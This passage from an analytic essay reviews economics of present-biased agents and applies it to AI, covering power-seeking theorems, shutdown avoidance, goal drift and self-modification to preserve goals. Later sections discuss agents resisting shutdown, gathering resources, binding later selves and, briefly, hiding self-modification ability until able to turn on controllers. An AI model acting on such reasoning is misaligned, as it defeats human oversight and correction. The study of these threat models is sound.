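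| Agent | θ = 1 (logarithmic) | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 48 | 6.9 |
| Resolute | 48 | 6.9 |
| Sophisticated | 31 | 4.2 |
| Naive | 31 | 3.9 |

Changing θ affects accumulation much more here than adding present bias does. An agent with θ = 2 knows it will be richer later and dislikes uneven consumption, so it spends more now. A consistent agent with θ = 2 ends up with far less than a present-biased agent with logarithmic utility.

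The naive and sophisticated agents no longer save the same amount. A sophisticated agent foresees that its later selves will overspend. Saving is less attractive because some of the money will go on consumption it would not have chosen. But overspending will also leave its more distant selves poorer, which makes it want to leave them more. The two effects cancel under logarithmic utility. The sophisticated agent saves more than the naive one when θ is above 1, because the second effect is then stronger, and less when θ is below 1. Groneck and colleagues prove that this holds for every discount function that makes the agent inconsistent, including one that is biased towards the future. The rule fails if the agent has a risky income from work or cannot borrow, because the share of wealth its later selves consume will then depend on how much wealth they have.

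A naive agent with θ = 2 still saves like some exponential agent if the interest rate never changes. Borissov and colleagues prove that, with this family of utility functions, this equivalence fails once the interest rate varies, unless utility is logarithmic. When it fails, an observer with good enough data could in principle detect the inconsistency, although the agent would still be saving.

### Illiquid assets and easy credit

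A sophisticated agent can also protect its savings by putting them where its later selves cannot reach them quickly. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) models a consumer with a liquid asset, which is available immediately, and an illiquid one, which the consumer must decide to sell one period before receiving the money. Houses and pensions work roughly like the illiquid asset, and by Laibson's count illiquid assets made up over two thirds of American households' assets in 1994.

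The delay keeps present bias from affecting how much of the illiquid asset the consumer sells. On Monday the consumer decides how much money to release for Tuesday by weighing Tuesday against later days. All of those days are in the future, so β multiplies each of them and drops out of the comparison. On Tuesday the consumer would like to spend more, but it is too late to release more money for that day. In the long run, an economy of such consumers therefore accumulates the same amount of capital whatever the value of β. With Laibson's figures, that amount is three years' worth of output.

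Instant credit undoes this, because illiquid assets no longer commit consumers to anything if they can borrow against them immediately. The capital stock falls from 3 years of output to 2.7 with β = 0.6, and to 1.8 with β = 0.2. Consumers are also worse off by their own standards. With β = 0.6, they would want a one-off payment of 9% of annual output to accept instant credit.

Laibson suggests that this helps explain why Americans began to save less in the 1980s. The proportion of families with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16% in 1970 to 54% in 1989. Personal saving averaged 7.3% of disposable income from 1946 to 1984, but 5.3% over the following decade. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence for this cause because it comes from one country in a period when much else changed.

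An agent that gains a way to commit to future choices may save less at first and become much richer later. In one of Barro's simulations, households suddenly become able to fix all their future consumption. They immediately consume 76% more, because they can now force their later selves to make up for it. The capital stock stays below its previous path for about five years, but in the long run it is 96% higher, or 29% higher if capital plays a smaller part in production. The effects are this large only because the households discount the near future at about 50% a year, and at about 20% the long-run gain is between 8% and 23%.

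Present bias may therefore affect the form of an agent's wealth more than the amount. *The Hyperbolic Consumption Model* (Angeletos, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) simulated American households over a lifetime, with realistic incomes, credit cards and an illiquid asset similar to a house. Exponential households with δ = 0.944 and present-biased ones with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.957 reached the same typical wealth by their fifties, about 3.2 times their annual income. The two values of δ were chosen to produce this match, so it shows that a small increase in long-run patience can make up for a large present bias, not that present-biased people save as much as others. The present-biased households kept more of their wealth in illiquid form and owed more on credit cards, often at the same time. Naive and sophisticated households behaved almost identically.

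### Choosing between payments at the market rate

Credit also affects which opportunities an agent takes. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent that can borrow and lend at interest rate i will treat X now as equal to Y in t periods whenever X(1 + i)^t = Y. This is exponential discounting with γ = 1/(1 + i), whatever the agent's own attitude to delay.

On Monday, their agent hopes to wait for 30 on Wednesday, but on Tuesday it takes 16 immediately. Suppose the rewards are money and the agent can borrow at 5% a day. On Tuesday it can then choose the 30 and borrow against it, which gives it 30/1.05, or about 28.6, to spend that day. This is better than 16 even for an agent that cares only about Tuesday. The agent also prefers the 30 on Monday, so its choice never reverses.

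The agent is as impatient as before, but this now affects only how quickly it spends its money. It chooses the investment with the highest market value, just as a patient agent would, even if the returns are decades away. From these choices alone, an observer would learn the interest rate but nothing about the agent's preferences.

This works only if someone will lend to the agent at about the rate it can earn by lending, and if the reward is something it can trade. No one can borrow against the benefits of next month's exercise, and an agent that no lender trusts has to choose by its own discount function. Where credit is available, it can increase accumulation by letting the agent choose the larger payment, but it can also reduce accumulation by letting the agent spend its savings sooner, as Laibson's consumers do.

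### Whether others could drain such an agent

An agent might earn and save well and still lose everything to people who exploit its preference reversals. In a money pump, also called a Dutch book, the agent accepts a series of trades one by one and ends up with less than it started with. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent is vulnerable to a money pump if it is naive and cannot borrow.

Suppose that on Monday the agent owns a claim to 16 on Tuesday, which it values at 8. A trader offers to swap this for a claim to 30 on Wednesday, for a fee of 1. The agent values the new claim at 10, or 9 after the fee, so it accepts. On Tuesday the trader offers to take the claim back for 16 immediately, less a fee of 0.5. The agent now values the claim at 15 and the offer at 15.5, so it accepts again. It ends up with the 16 it would have received anyway, minus 1.5 in fees, and the trader never has to pay the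 30.

A sophisticated agent declines the first trade. It knows on Monday that it would accept the second, so it treats the two as a single deal in which it pays 1 now to receive 15.5 on Tuesday instead of 16. That deal is worth −1 + ½(15.5) = 6.75, less than the 8 it already has. If the trader could promise never to come back, the agent would pay the fee, since the first trade would then commit it to waiting. A resolute agent accepts the first trade but refuses the second and collects the 30, leaving the trader with a large loss.

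In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) works through a similar pump for a naive consumer who has 3 units to consume on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third. The consumer has logarithmic utility, β = ½ and δ = 1. A trader with no competitors first offers to spread the later consumption more evenly, then on the second day offers to move some of it forward again. The consumer ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92 units, less on every day than without the trades, and the trader has taken about 6% of the consumer's units.

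The trader's profit depends on a lack of competition. In the first pump, the trader buys back a claim to 30 for 15.5. If others could lend at 5% a day, they would pay up to 28.6 for the same claim, and the agent would sell to the highest bidder. Knowing this, the trader would not have offered the first swap. In Laibson's example, competition leads to trades at fair prices, and the consumer ends up with 3, 2 and 1 again.

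*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves that when markets are competitive and everyone trades at the prices that balance supply and demand, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. This holds however the consumer discounts the future and however wrong they are about their own future choices. An earlier version (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) adds that when trading is costly, money pumps are plausible only for agents that mispredict their own behaviour.

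The theorem assumes that utility is time-separable, meaning that the agent values each day's consumption separately and adds up the results, as all the agents so far have done. According to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, a consumer whose tastes change is generally open to money pumps, and is safe from them in a market only if their preferences meet this assumption or another condition. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where no set of prices balances supply and demand. *Non-Existence of Competitive Equilibria with Dynamically Inconsistent Preferences* (Gabrieli and Ghosal, 2009) constructs such a case with only three periods and a sophisticated consumer.

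An agent can also keep all its wealth and still use it badly. In Laibson's example, a consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of consumption on three successive days. With free trade at fair prices, the consumer ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, but all three selves would have preferred the original amounts. The first self cannot keep to them because the second self would trade away part of the third day's consumption. Competition also does not stop firms from charging hidden fees. Laibson describes a $30 printer that would use about $2,400 of ink over four years, and argues that rivals gain little by pointing out such costs, since a customer who understands them can buy the cheap product and avoid the expensive extras.

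Money pumps are therefore a danger mainly to naive agents that deal with a single powerful trader. Even then, the trader can charge no more than the agent thinks it is gaining, which in the example is 2 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. These fees could ruin an agent that never learns if they were repeated often enough, but they give little reason to expect a sophisticated agent to stay poor.

### Whether patient agents end up with everything

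Patient agents may threaten a present-biased agent's position more than exploiters do, because patient agents can accumulate more wealth without trading unfairly. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that if some people are more patient than others, the most patient will eventually own all the capital. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved a version of this for an economy in which no one can borrow. After a finite time, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others have only their wages.

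Drugeon and Wigniolle extend the result to agents with present bias. Under logarithmic utility, the winner is the agent that consumes the smallest share of its wealth, (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + βδ), so an agent can make up for a strong present bias with a high δ. The agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 consumes 1.42% of its wealth each period. It would lose to an exponential agent with γ = 0.99, which consumes 1%, but outlast one with γ = 0.98, which consumes 2%. Time-consistent preferences therefore give an agent no advantage in this contest unless it also saves more.

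The present-biased agent can even become poorer in absolute terms. The 31-fold growth calculated earlier depends on the return staying at 5%. But as the patient agent accumulates capital, the return falls until it is just enough to keep that agent's wealth constant, which is about 1% a period with γ = 0.99. At that return, the present-biased agent consumes more than it earns, and its wealth shrinks by about 0.4% each period.

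This takes a long time. If these two agents start with equal wealth, the present-biased one owns 39% of the total after 100 periods and about 1.4% after 1,000. Whether the delay matters depends on how long a period is and what an agent can do with its wealth in the meantime.

Which agent ends up richest can also depend on technology. Drugeon and Wigniolle consider an economy with a constant return, where agents care less about spreading consumption evenly than agents with logarithmic utility do (θ is below 1). They compare an agent with a high δ but a strong present bias to one with a lower δ and a weaker bias. If the second agent gives more weight to the next period overall, its wealth grows faster when returns are low. The first agent's wealth grows faster once returns are high enough, so the agent with the stronger present bias may become the richest in a very productive economy.

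Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* studies an economy that new agents keep entering with no wealth. Depending on the circumstances, the most patient agents may end up with all the capital, or less patient ones may keep some of it permanently.

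## Whether agents with drifting goals still seek resources and options

An agent whose goals drift may not know what it will want later, unlike the savers described so far, who may only disagree with their later selves about when to spend. Economists have studied a small version of this problem, in which an agent decides today which options it will have tomorrow.

### Larger menus and smaller menus

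Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, models an agent that picks a menu of options first and one option from it later. Suppose the agent will choose a drink tomorrow and is equally likely to want tea or coffee by then. The drink it wants will be worth 10 to it, and the other one 4. A menu with only tea is worth ½(10) + ½(4) = 7, and so is a menu with only coffee. A menu with both is worth 10, because the agent will get what it wants either way. Adding the second drink is therefore worth 3 to the agent.

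An agent that knew it would want tea would place no value on also having coffee on the menu. It would judge each menu by its best item, so it would never value two menus combined more than the better of the two. Kreps replaces that assumption with a weaker one, that removing items never improves a menu. He finds conditions under which such an agent behaves as if it had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by the best item it offers under each taste. An agent whose goals don't drift would behave the same way if it were waiting to learn whether tomorrow will be hot, and so which drink it will want.

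The list may also be wrong. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, compare the menus an agent picks with what it later picks from them. An agent that pays to have coffee on the menu and then orders it half the time has foreseen its own tastes. If it would pay nothing to add coffee but still orders it half the time, it has overlooked one of its tastes, and is naive about drift in the way other agents are naive about present bias.

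Some agents prefer the smaller menu. In Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, someone who wants a vegetarian lunch in the morning expects to crave a hamburger by noon, and so chooses a restaurant that does not serve them. Gul and Pesendorfer give each item x two numbers. The first, u(x), is how much the agent values it when it can commit in advance, and the second, v(x), is how tempting it is. A menu A is then worth

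U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over the items on the menu. The agent picks the item with the highest u + v, and the menu's value falls by the strength of the greatest temptation on it.

Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 4. The vegetarian meal alone is worth 10 and the hamburger alone is worth 4. With both on the menu, the agent picks the vegetarian meal, since its u + v is 10 and the hamburger's is 8. But the menu is worth only 10 − 4 = 6, because resisting the hamburger lowers its value by 4. If the hamburger had v = 8, the agent would give in, and the menu with both would be worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as the hamburger alone. In both cases the agent would pay to have the hamburger taken off the menu.

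Gul and Pesendorfer's agent has the same preferences in the morning and at noon, and it dislikes the larger menu because resisting temptation is unpleasant. However, an agent that always gives in behaves like Strotz's consumer, whose later self ranks the options differently. An agent's menu choices may not show which kind it is. In *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, Dekel and Lipman (2012) study agents that do not know which temptation they will face. They prove that if a struggle with uncertain temptations can explain an agent's choice of menus, so can later selves that never resist.

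### Whose satisfaction counts

A drifting agent may want the larger or the smaller menu, depending on whether its present self wants its later selves to get what they will want then. Suppose the agent wants tea today and has an even chance of wanting coffee tomorrow. As before, the preferred drink is worth 10 and the other is worth 4.

| How the present self judges the menu | Tea only | Tea and coffee |
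|---|---|---|
| By what the later self will want | 7 | 10 |
| By what the present self wants | 10 | 7 |

In the second row, the larger menu is worth 7 because half the time the later self will order coffee, which the present self values at 4. If the present self gives weight w to the later self's view and 1 − w to its own, the larger menu is worth 7 + 3w and the smaller one 10 − 3w. The present self then prefers the larger menu if w is more than a half. With these payoffs, the threshold stays at a half however likely the change of taste is, though a less likely change makes the difference in value between the menus smaller.

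*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's model so that one agent can want flexibility in case some tastes arise and commitment in case others do. People often want both. Someone may save for retirement so that they can travel or garden, whichever they turn out to prefer, but also make sure they cannot gamble the money away.

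Money, computing power and influence give their owner many options. If an agent wants its later selves satisfied, it has more reason to gather these resources the less it knows about its future goals. A naive agent does not expect its goals to change, so it gathers whatever would serve its present goal, as Bostrom's argument predicts.

The remaining case is an agent that foresees drift and cares only about its present goal. Suppose it has a 1% chance each period of losing that goal for good, and doesn't care what its later selves do after that. Anything it saves for use t periods from now is worth 0.99^t times as much as it would be to an agent with a fixed goal. A constant risk of death produces the same exponential discounting. At 1% a period the discounting is mild, so the agent still has good reason to gather resources. If the chance were 50%, it would have little reason to save anything.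 Saving is even less attractive if the later selves would work against the present goal. The agent might then spend early, or convert its resources into a form that serves only that goal, as the founder of a charity does by writing its purpose into the charter.

### The power-seeking theorems

These menu models take the agent's possible tastes as given. Another group of results asks what agents would do across nearly all the goals they could have. In Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and discounts exponentially at a rate γ. It follows an optimal policy, meaning one that gets the most discounted reward possible. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

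POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state, V* is the most the agent could get starting from there, and E averages over many possible reward functions. The first factor keeps the number finite when the agent is very patient. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of ½. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it likes better has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

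"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if one action makes available a copy of every option another action offers, plus more options, the first is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. The copy must also match in timing, and the authors describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy. Their result on shutdown needs less symmetry, but it assumes an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. That agent tends to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single state that it can never leave.

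Both results rest on a counting argument. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. The utilities 10, 6, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 6 of these, shutdown has a utility of 10, so the agent shuts down. Swapping shutdown's utility with that of any other outcome then gives an assignment in which the agent stays on. Three swaps for each of the 6 assignments give 18 different assignments, so the agent stays on in three quarters of the 24.

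*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that an agent need not be optimal to tend to seek power. Its way of deciding only has to be retargetable. Roughly, this means that whenever the agent picks from the smaller set of outcomes, rearranging the utilities would make it pick from the larger one. If n different rearrangements do this without overlapping, the agent does not favour the smaller set in at least n/(n + 1) of all the orders of the utilities. Any agent that decides purely by the expected utilities of its options is retargetable. An agent that always picks the worst outcome also stays on in three orders out of four. One that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 shuts down a quarter of the time, averaged over all the orders. The theorem does not apply to an agent that shuts down whatever its utilities are, because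 that agent is not retargetable.

Retargetability does not require consistency over time, so the theorem may apply to agents with inconsistent preferences. If all four outcomes arrive after the same delay, a hyperbolic discounter ranks them exactly as an exponential one does. Unequal delays can change how many orders lead the agent to stay on. Suppose the agent gets the utility of shutdown immediately and that of any other outcome two days later. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 gives the later outcomes a weight of ⅓, so a utility of 10 from staying on is worth only 3.3. The agent therefore shuts down whenever shutdown has a utility of 10 or 6, which is the case in half the orders. An exponential agent that gave a two-day delay the same weight would do the same, so impatience alone weakens the tendency to stay on here.

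Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player searches a temple for keys, swords and other treasure. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it leave. A program that can explore the next three rooms will stay in the first only if a key earns more reward than a sword, so swapping those two rewards makes it leave.

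### Redrawing the goal every period

The theorems are based on counting the goals an agent might have had, and a drifting agent could hold many of those goals in turn. In an extreme case, the four utilities are reshuffled at random every period, and each new self decides again whether to stay on. Each self has a 75% chance of staying on, so the chance that ten in a row do so is 0.75^10, or 5.6%, and on average the agent shuts down in its fourth period. An agent that drew its goal once and kept it would have a 75% chance of still being on after ten periods.

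These selves are naive, since each expects to choose the outcome it likes best. Suppose instead that each self knows a later one with unrelated goals will choose. To a self that cares only about its own goal, staying on is then worth the average of the other three utilities. Shutdown beats that average when its utility is 10 or 6, so only half the selves stay on. Staying on had an advantage in the original count because the agent could pick the best of three outcomes, and it loses that advantage when a later self picks. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow proves a general result of this kind, that random desires are as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse.

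A self that cares only about satisfying its successor always stays on, because the successor will value its favourite of the three outcomes at 9 on average, while it would value the shutdown outcome at 4.75.

| What each self expects and wants | Selves that stay on | Chance that ten in a row stay on |
|---|---|---|
| Expects to keep its goal | 3 in 4 | 5.6% |
| Foresees the change, cares only about its own goal | 1 in 2 | 0.1% |
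| Foresees the change, wants later selves satisfied | All | 100% |

The agent's view of its later selves therefore matters more here than the number of outcomes, though a large enough number can dominate. If staying on led to a thousand outcomes instead of three, ten naive selves in a row would all stay on 99% of the time. The table also leaves out other people, and whether an agent would resist someone who tried to switch it off depends on more than whether it would choose shutdown itself.

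### Irreversible acts

An agent whose goals drift is less likely to keep doing any one thing, but more likely to do a given thing at least once. Suppose 1% of possible goals favour some irreversible harmful act, and the agent can carry it out in any period. If the agent draws its goal once, it has a 1% chance of wanting to do it. If the goal is redrawn every period, the chance that the agent wants to do it in at least one of 100 periods is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. By then, it may also have resources it saved earlier for other goals.

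Both figures depend heavily on the draws being independent. Suppose in each period the agent usually keeps its goal and only sometimes draws a new one.

| Chance of a new goal each period | Naive agent stays on for ten periods | Some self in 100 favours the harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1% |
| 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 50% | 23% | 40% |
| 100% | 5.6% | 63% |

Even the middle rows depend on the assumption that a new goal is unrelated to the old one. Real drift may be gradual, in which case an agent that starts far from any harmful goal is very unlikely to reach one soon. Drift may also have a direction, which could eventually bring the chance of harm close to zero or close to certainty. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's model to many periods and covers both agents who believe the odds of each future taste are the same every period and agents who believe those odds depend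 on their current taste. The second belief seems closer to how goals would usually change.

Shutdown can also be irreversible, which lowers the risk. If each period brings a 1% chance of the harmful act and a 25% chance that the agent shuts itself down for good, the harmful act comes first about 4% of the time (0.01/0.26). The 63% figure is for an agent that keeps running for all 100 periods. These numbers aren't estimates for any real system, but they illustrate how much the risk depends on the rate of drift and on which irreversible act is easier to reach.

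### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad accepts the theorems but denies that they support the conclusions people draw from them. He argues that showing that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's future requires a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue something, such as power, far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown, but they only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They also define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent might want power for a purpose such as saving whales.

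This is a fair criticism of the step from seeking options to causing catastrophe. Gallow adds that an agent might have fewer choices in a world without humans, because other deliberating agents tend to force decisions on it. The criticism is weaker against the modest claim that many agents have a reason to want some resources.

Thorstad's second objection is that the count depends on how one divides the outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland contained nine outcomes and staying on led to three, then by the counting argument, agents would enter Dreamland under three quarters of the possible preference orderings. Designers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference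 between counting one sheep and counting another. That seems right, but it means the number of states was never a good guide to what such an agent would do. A count is informative only if the agent could plausibly value the outcomes independently of each other.

Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's values shows little about how it will behave, since it acts on the values it has. In his example, he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were also options, most rearrangements would make him a criminal. The fact that his values could be rearranged this way doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime, and he says it is "by more than the grace of God" that he lacks such values.

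Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "most" gives every rearrangement equal weight, although some rewards are likelier than others because designers try to choose good ones. They answer that it may still be hard to find rewards that do not favour harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards in training would give an agent different internal goals, so real training could be retargetable too. In the 2024 version of his paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad replies that the difficulty of choosing good rewards needs its own argument, since the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. In the 2026 version, he reports that the language model GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, rejected a suggestion to infect everyone with tumours. He offers this as evidence that capable systems understand more than their literal instructions.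 An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act, but it counts against treating all goals as equally likely.

Drift could weaken Thorstad's third objection. If an agent's values were reshuffled from time to time, its later selves would have the rearranged values, and it would matter a great deal that most rearrangements produce a criminal. But someone who now helps old ladies is much more likely to become slightly less helpful than to start robbing them. How far the theorems apply to a drifting agent therefore depends on how its goals change, which the theorems do not cover.

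### Random desires and better technology

Gallow grants the assumption, which Thorstad rejects, that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, but still finds most of the thesis unsupported. Such an agent does tend to preserve its desires, and to favour acts that leave less to chance and acts that allow more choices later.

Gallow illustrates the bias towards more choices with an agent that can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one tomorrow. When there are four prizes, the agent takes the first only if it likes that one best, so it waits three times in four, as in the shutdown example. A resolute agent waits because most of the available plans begin with waiting, while a sophisticated agent waits because it compares the first prize with the best of the other three.

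An agent that wants more choices may risk its life to get them. Suppose it can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying and face the same choice again if it lives. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a resolute agent with random desires will probably play.

A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that its models leave out actions like improving one's technology, which make later actions more effective. Gallow answered that two biases would then oppose each other, because plans that begin by gaining power are more numerous but also leave more to chance, and that it was hard to say which bias would be stronger. The commenter replied that comparing complete plans in pairs is the wrong test, because even if each plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one, nearly all the best plans might begin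 with the same step.

A small version of the commenter's example shows why the reply is good. An agent has ten moves, each of which can shift some quantity up or down by 0.01. It can also use one move to get a tool that makes every later shift ten times as large. The agent can shift the quantity by 0.1 in total without the tool, or by 0.9 if it gets the tool first. It should therefore start with the tool whether it wants the quantity as high or as low as possible. An agent that wants the quantity left alone has no use for the tool, so the argument applies only to goals that call for large changes.

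A drifting agent has less to gain from the tool because its later self may want to move the quantity the other way. If the agent expects to change direction halfway through and cares only about its present goal, it may do better to make a few small shifts without building the tool. When the agent cannot predict what it will want, Gallow's bias against leaving things to chance also gives it a reason not to stay on and gather power. An agent that does not foresee the change will build the tool anyway, and its later self will inherit it.

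## Whether an agent protects its present goals from change

An agent that foresees a change in its goals can try to prevent it. The mildest case is a hyperbolic discounter, which will want the same things tomorrow but will measure every delay from a new starting point. Miller and Yampolskiy treat its later self as a separate agent whose choices the present self can predict but not control. They build on an exception Omohundro allowed to his argument that agents protect their goals. An agent may gain by altering its utility function if others can see the change and behave better because of it. For example, an agent vulnerable to blackmail might make itself intrinsically dislike giving in, so that nobody gains by threatening it. If later selves count as other agents, a time-inconsistent agent may also gain by changing the preferences those selves will have.

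### Rewriting the weights

Miller and Yampolskiy's agent starts with the weight 1/(1 + t) on whatever it will consume t periods from now. They suggest that it could replace this with

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of periods since it made the change. At the moment of the change m is 0, so its preferences stay as they were. After that, every date keeps the weight it had at that moment, because each day that passes reduces t by one and raises m by one.

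In their example, the agent prefers on Monday to wait for 30 on Wednesday rather than take 16 on Tuesday, because it values the 30 at 10 and the 16 at 8. If it rewrites itself on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday. The 30 then has a weight of ⅓ and the 16 a weight of ½, so their values are still 10 and 8, and the agent waits. It has made itself resolute, and none of its later selves will want to undo the change.

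Monday's self would give up any amount less than 2 for this. A naive agent would give up nothing, because it expects to wait anyway. An exponential discounter has nothing to gain, because its rankings never reverse. It has no reason of this kind to become more patient, however impatient it is.

Each self wants to lock in its own preferences, so the outcome depends on which one acts first. If the agent waits until Tuesday to make the change, it will lock in its Tuesday weights and take the 16.

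Rewriting also makes the agent more patient as it gets older. Before the change, a delay of one day always halves the value of a reward. Ninety-nine days after the change, a one-day delay removes only about 1% of the value, and it takes a 100-day delay to halve it. A developer might give a program steep hyperbolic discounting to keep it from making long plans, but if the program could rewrite itself, it might be making them within a few months. Steep exponential discounting would not have this problem.

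Miller and Yampolskiy say that the present self must object to the choices its later self would make, because otherwise its utility function would already weight each date as the later self will, and there would be no inconsistency. But a present self might care to some extent about whether its later selves get what they want, like the agents that choose menus for themselves. This concern seems to be part of its present utility function too. If so, the argument shows only that an agent wants its present preferences carried out, and those may include letting later selves decide.

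### Binding the later self

An agent that cannot rewrite itself may use a commitment device, which removes or penalises options its later self would otherwise take. Miller and Yampolskiy describe someone who wants to play video games today and clean their room tomorrow, but knows that tomorrow they will want to play again. This person could clean half the room today, or promise their roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow night.

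The penalty can be small. On Tuesday, Miller and Yampolskiy's agent values the immediate 16 at only 1 more than the 30 it could have on Wednesday. If on Monday it promises to pay someone 2 if it takes the 16, it will wait and never have to pay. But this works only if the other person refuses to renegotiate. On Tuesday the agent would pay up to 1 to be released, and the other person gets nothing if the agent waits, so both gain by cancelling the promise. An agent that has rewritten its weights doesn't have this problem, because its later self doesn't want to be released.

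Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that an agent might deliberately weaken its later self by reducing its intelligence and resources, or by hiding or corrupting its information. The later self would know what its earlier self wanted, share most of those preferences, and know that the earlier self had been much better at making decisions. It might therefore follow the old plan rather than risk a serious mistake for the small gain of following its own preferences. The strategy fails if the later self will face more situations than the earlier one can leave instructions for. It is also dangerous for the agent, since a less intelligent self may carry out the plan badly.

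Commitment devices work by closing off options, so an agent that relies on them will deliberately take irreversible actions. If its plan turns out to be a mistake, the agent may be unable to abandon it, even after learning something that its earlier self would have wanted it to act on.

### Reasons to leave the weights alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an artificial general intelligence might not rewrite its discount function, at least at first. The strongest is that it may be unable to, because its creators may have blocked changes to its utility function, believing they had got it right. The agent would still have a reason to control its later self, and could use commitment devices to do so. Another of the six reasons is that an agent that can easily bind its later self doesn't need to rewrite its discount function. The agent protects its present preferences whether it rewrites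 the function or binds its later self.

An agent might also directly dislike modifying itself, perhaps because its designers gave it that dislike. Miller and Yampolskiy also imagine someone who most wants to marry a very charitable person but dislikes how such people put strangers before their own families. This person could perhaps remove the dislike, but would then become someone who doesn't mind being neglected by the person they love. The example shows why an agent might keep two conflicting goals. It is a less convincing reason to keep hyperbolic weights, because the agent can rewrite them without giving up any goal.

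An agent might also delay the change for two other reasons. An agent under human control might hide its ability to modify itself until it is strong enough to turn against the people controlling it. And an agent racing to capture resources in an expanding universe might not want to spend even a few nanoseconds on the change, since some resources move out of reach with every moment of delay. The first reason applies only to an agent that already plans to deceive people. Waiting also has a drawback, because the later self will fix its own weights rather than those of the self that decided to wait. This drawback should be negligible over a few nanoseconds but could be considerable over years.

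The last reason is time dilation. The new weights depend on how much time has passed since the change, and less time passes for a clock that moves very fast or sits in strong gravity. Suppose an agent with such weights sends a copy of itself to another solar system at high speed. When the copy returns, less time will have passed for it, so the two may disagree about what is worth waiting for. An agent only partly bound by its earlier plans might even travel near a black hole to change how much time had elapsed for it. An agent could avoid most of these problems by basing its weights on one chosen clock.

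A sophisticated agent that can easily rewrite itself therefore has little reason to stay inconsistent for long, unless it dislikes changing itself. Miller and Yampolskiy still expect inconsistency to be common at first, because most ways of discounting produce it and because a system might copy its preferences from people. They advise programmers who can choose a utility function to pick one that is consistent over time.

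### Omohundro's argument for keeping a goal

Omohundro argued that agents will protect their goals from change, just as a hyperbolic discounter that rewrites its weights protects its judgement about when things should happen. The argument in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009) begins with a system that can improve itself and so must be clear about its goals. A chess program that also has the goal of playing checkers needs a way to weigh the two goals each time it acts, and a utility function provides one. The system can then use that function to judge any proposed change to itself, including a change to the function.

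*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. The machine has only its present goal to judge by, so it compares how many paperclips each choice would lead to. It would make fewer if it came to care about ecosystems instead, so it keeps its goal. Omohundro concluded that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification. They would also protect whatever they use to measure utility, since an agent with a corrupted measure would pursue the wrong things.

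Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, because an intelligent agent will often change its subgoals as it learns. He also thinks that for software, keeping a goal may be more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little if one copy is destroyed, as long as another pursues the same goal.

Both accept that there are exceptions. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss out on good deals if others can't trust it. It could then make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. An agent may also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it may discard part of its utility function to save space. If a part has a one in a million chance of ever affecting a decision, and that decision would be worth 1,000, the part is worth 0.001, and the agent should delete it if the freed space is worth more. Threats can also give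 an agent reason to change its goals. Suppose a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If obeying would lead to more paperclips in the end, then obeying serves its present goal.

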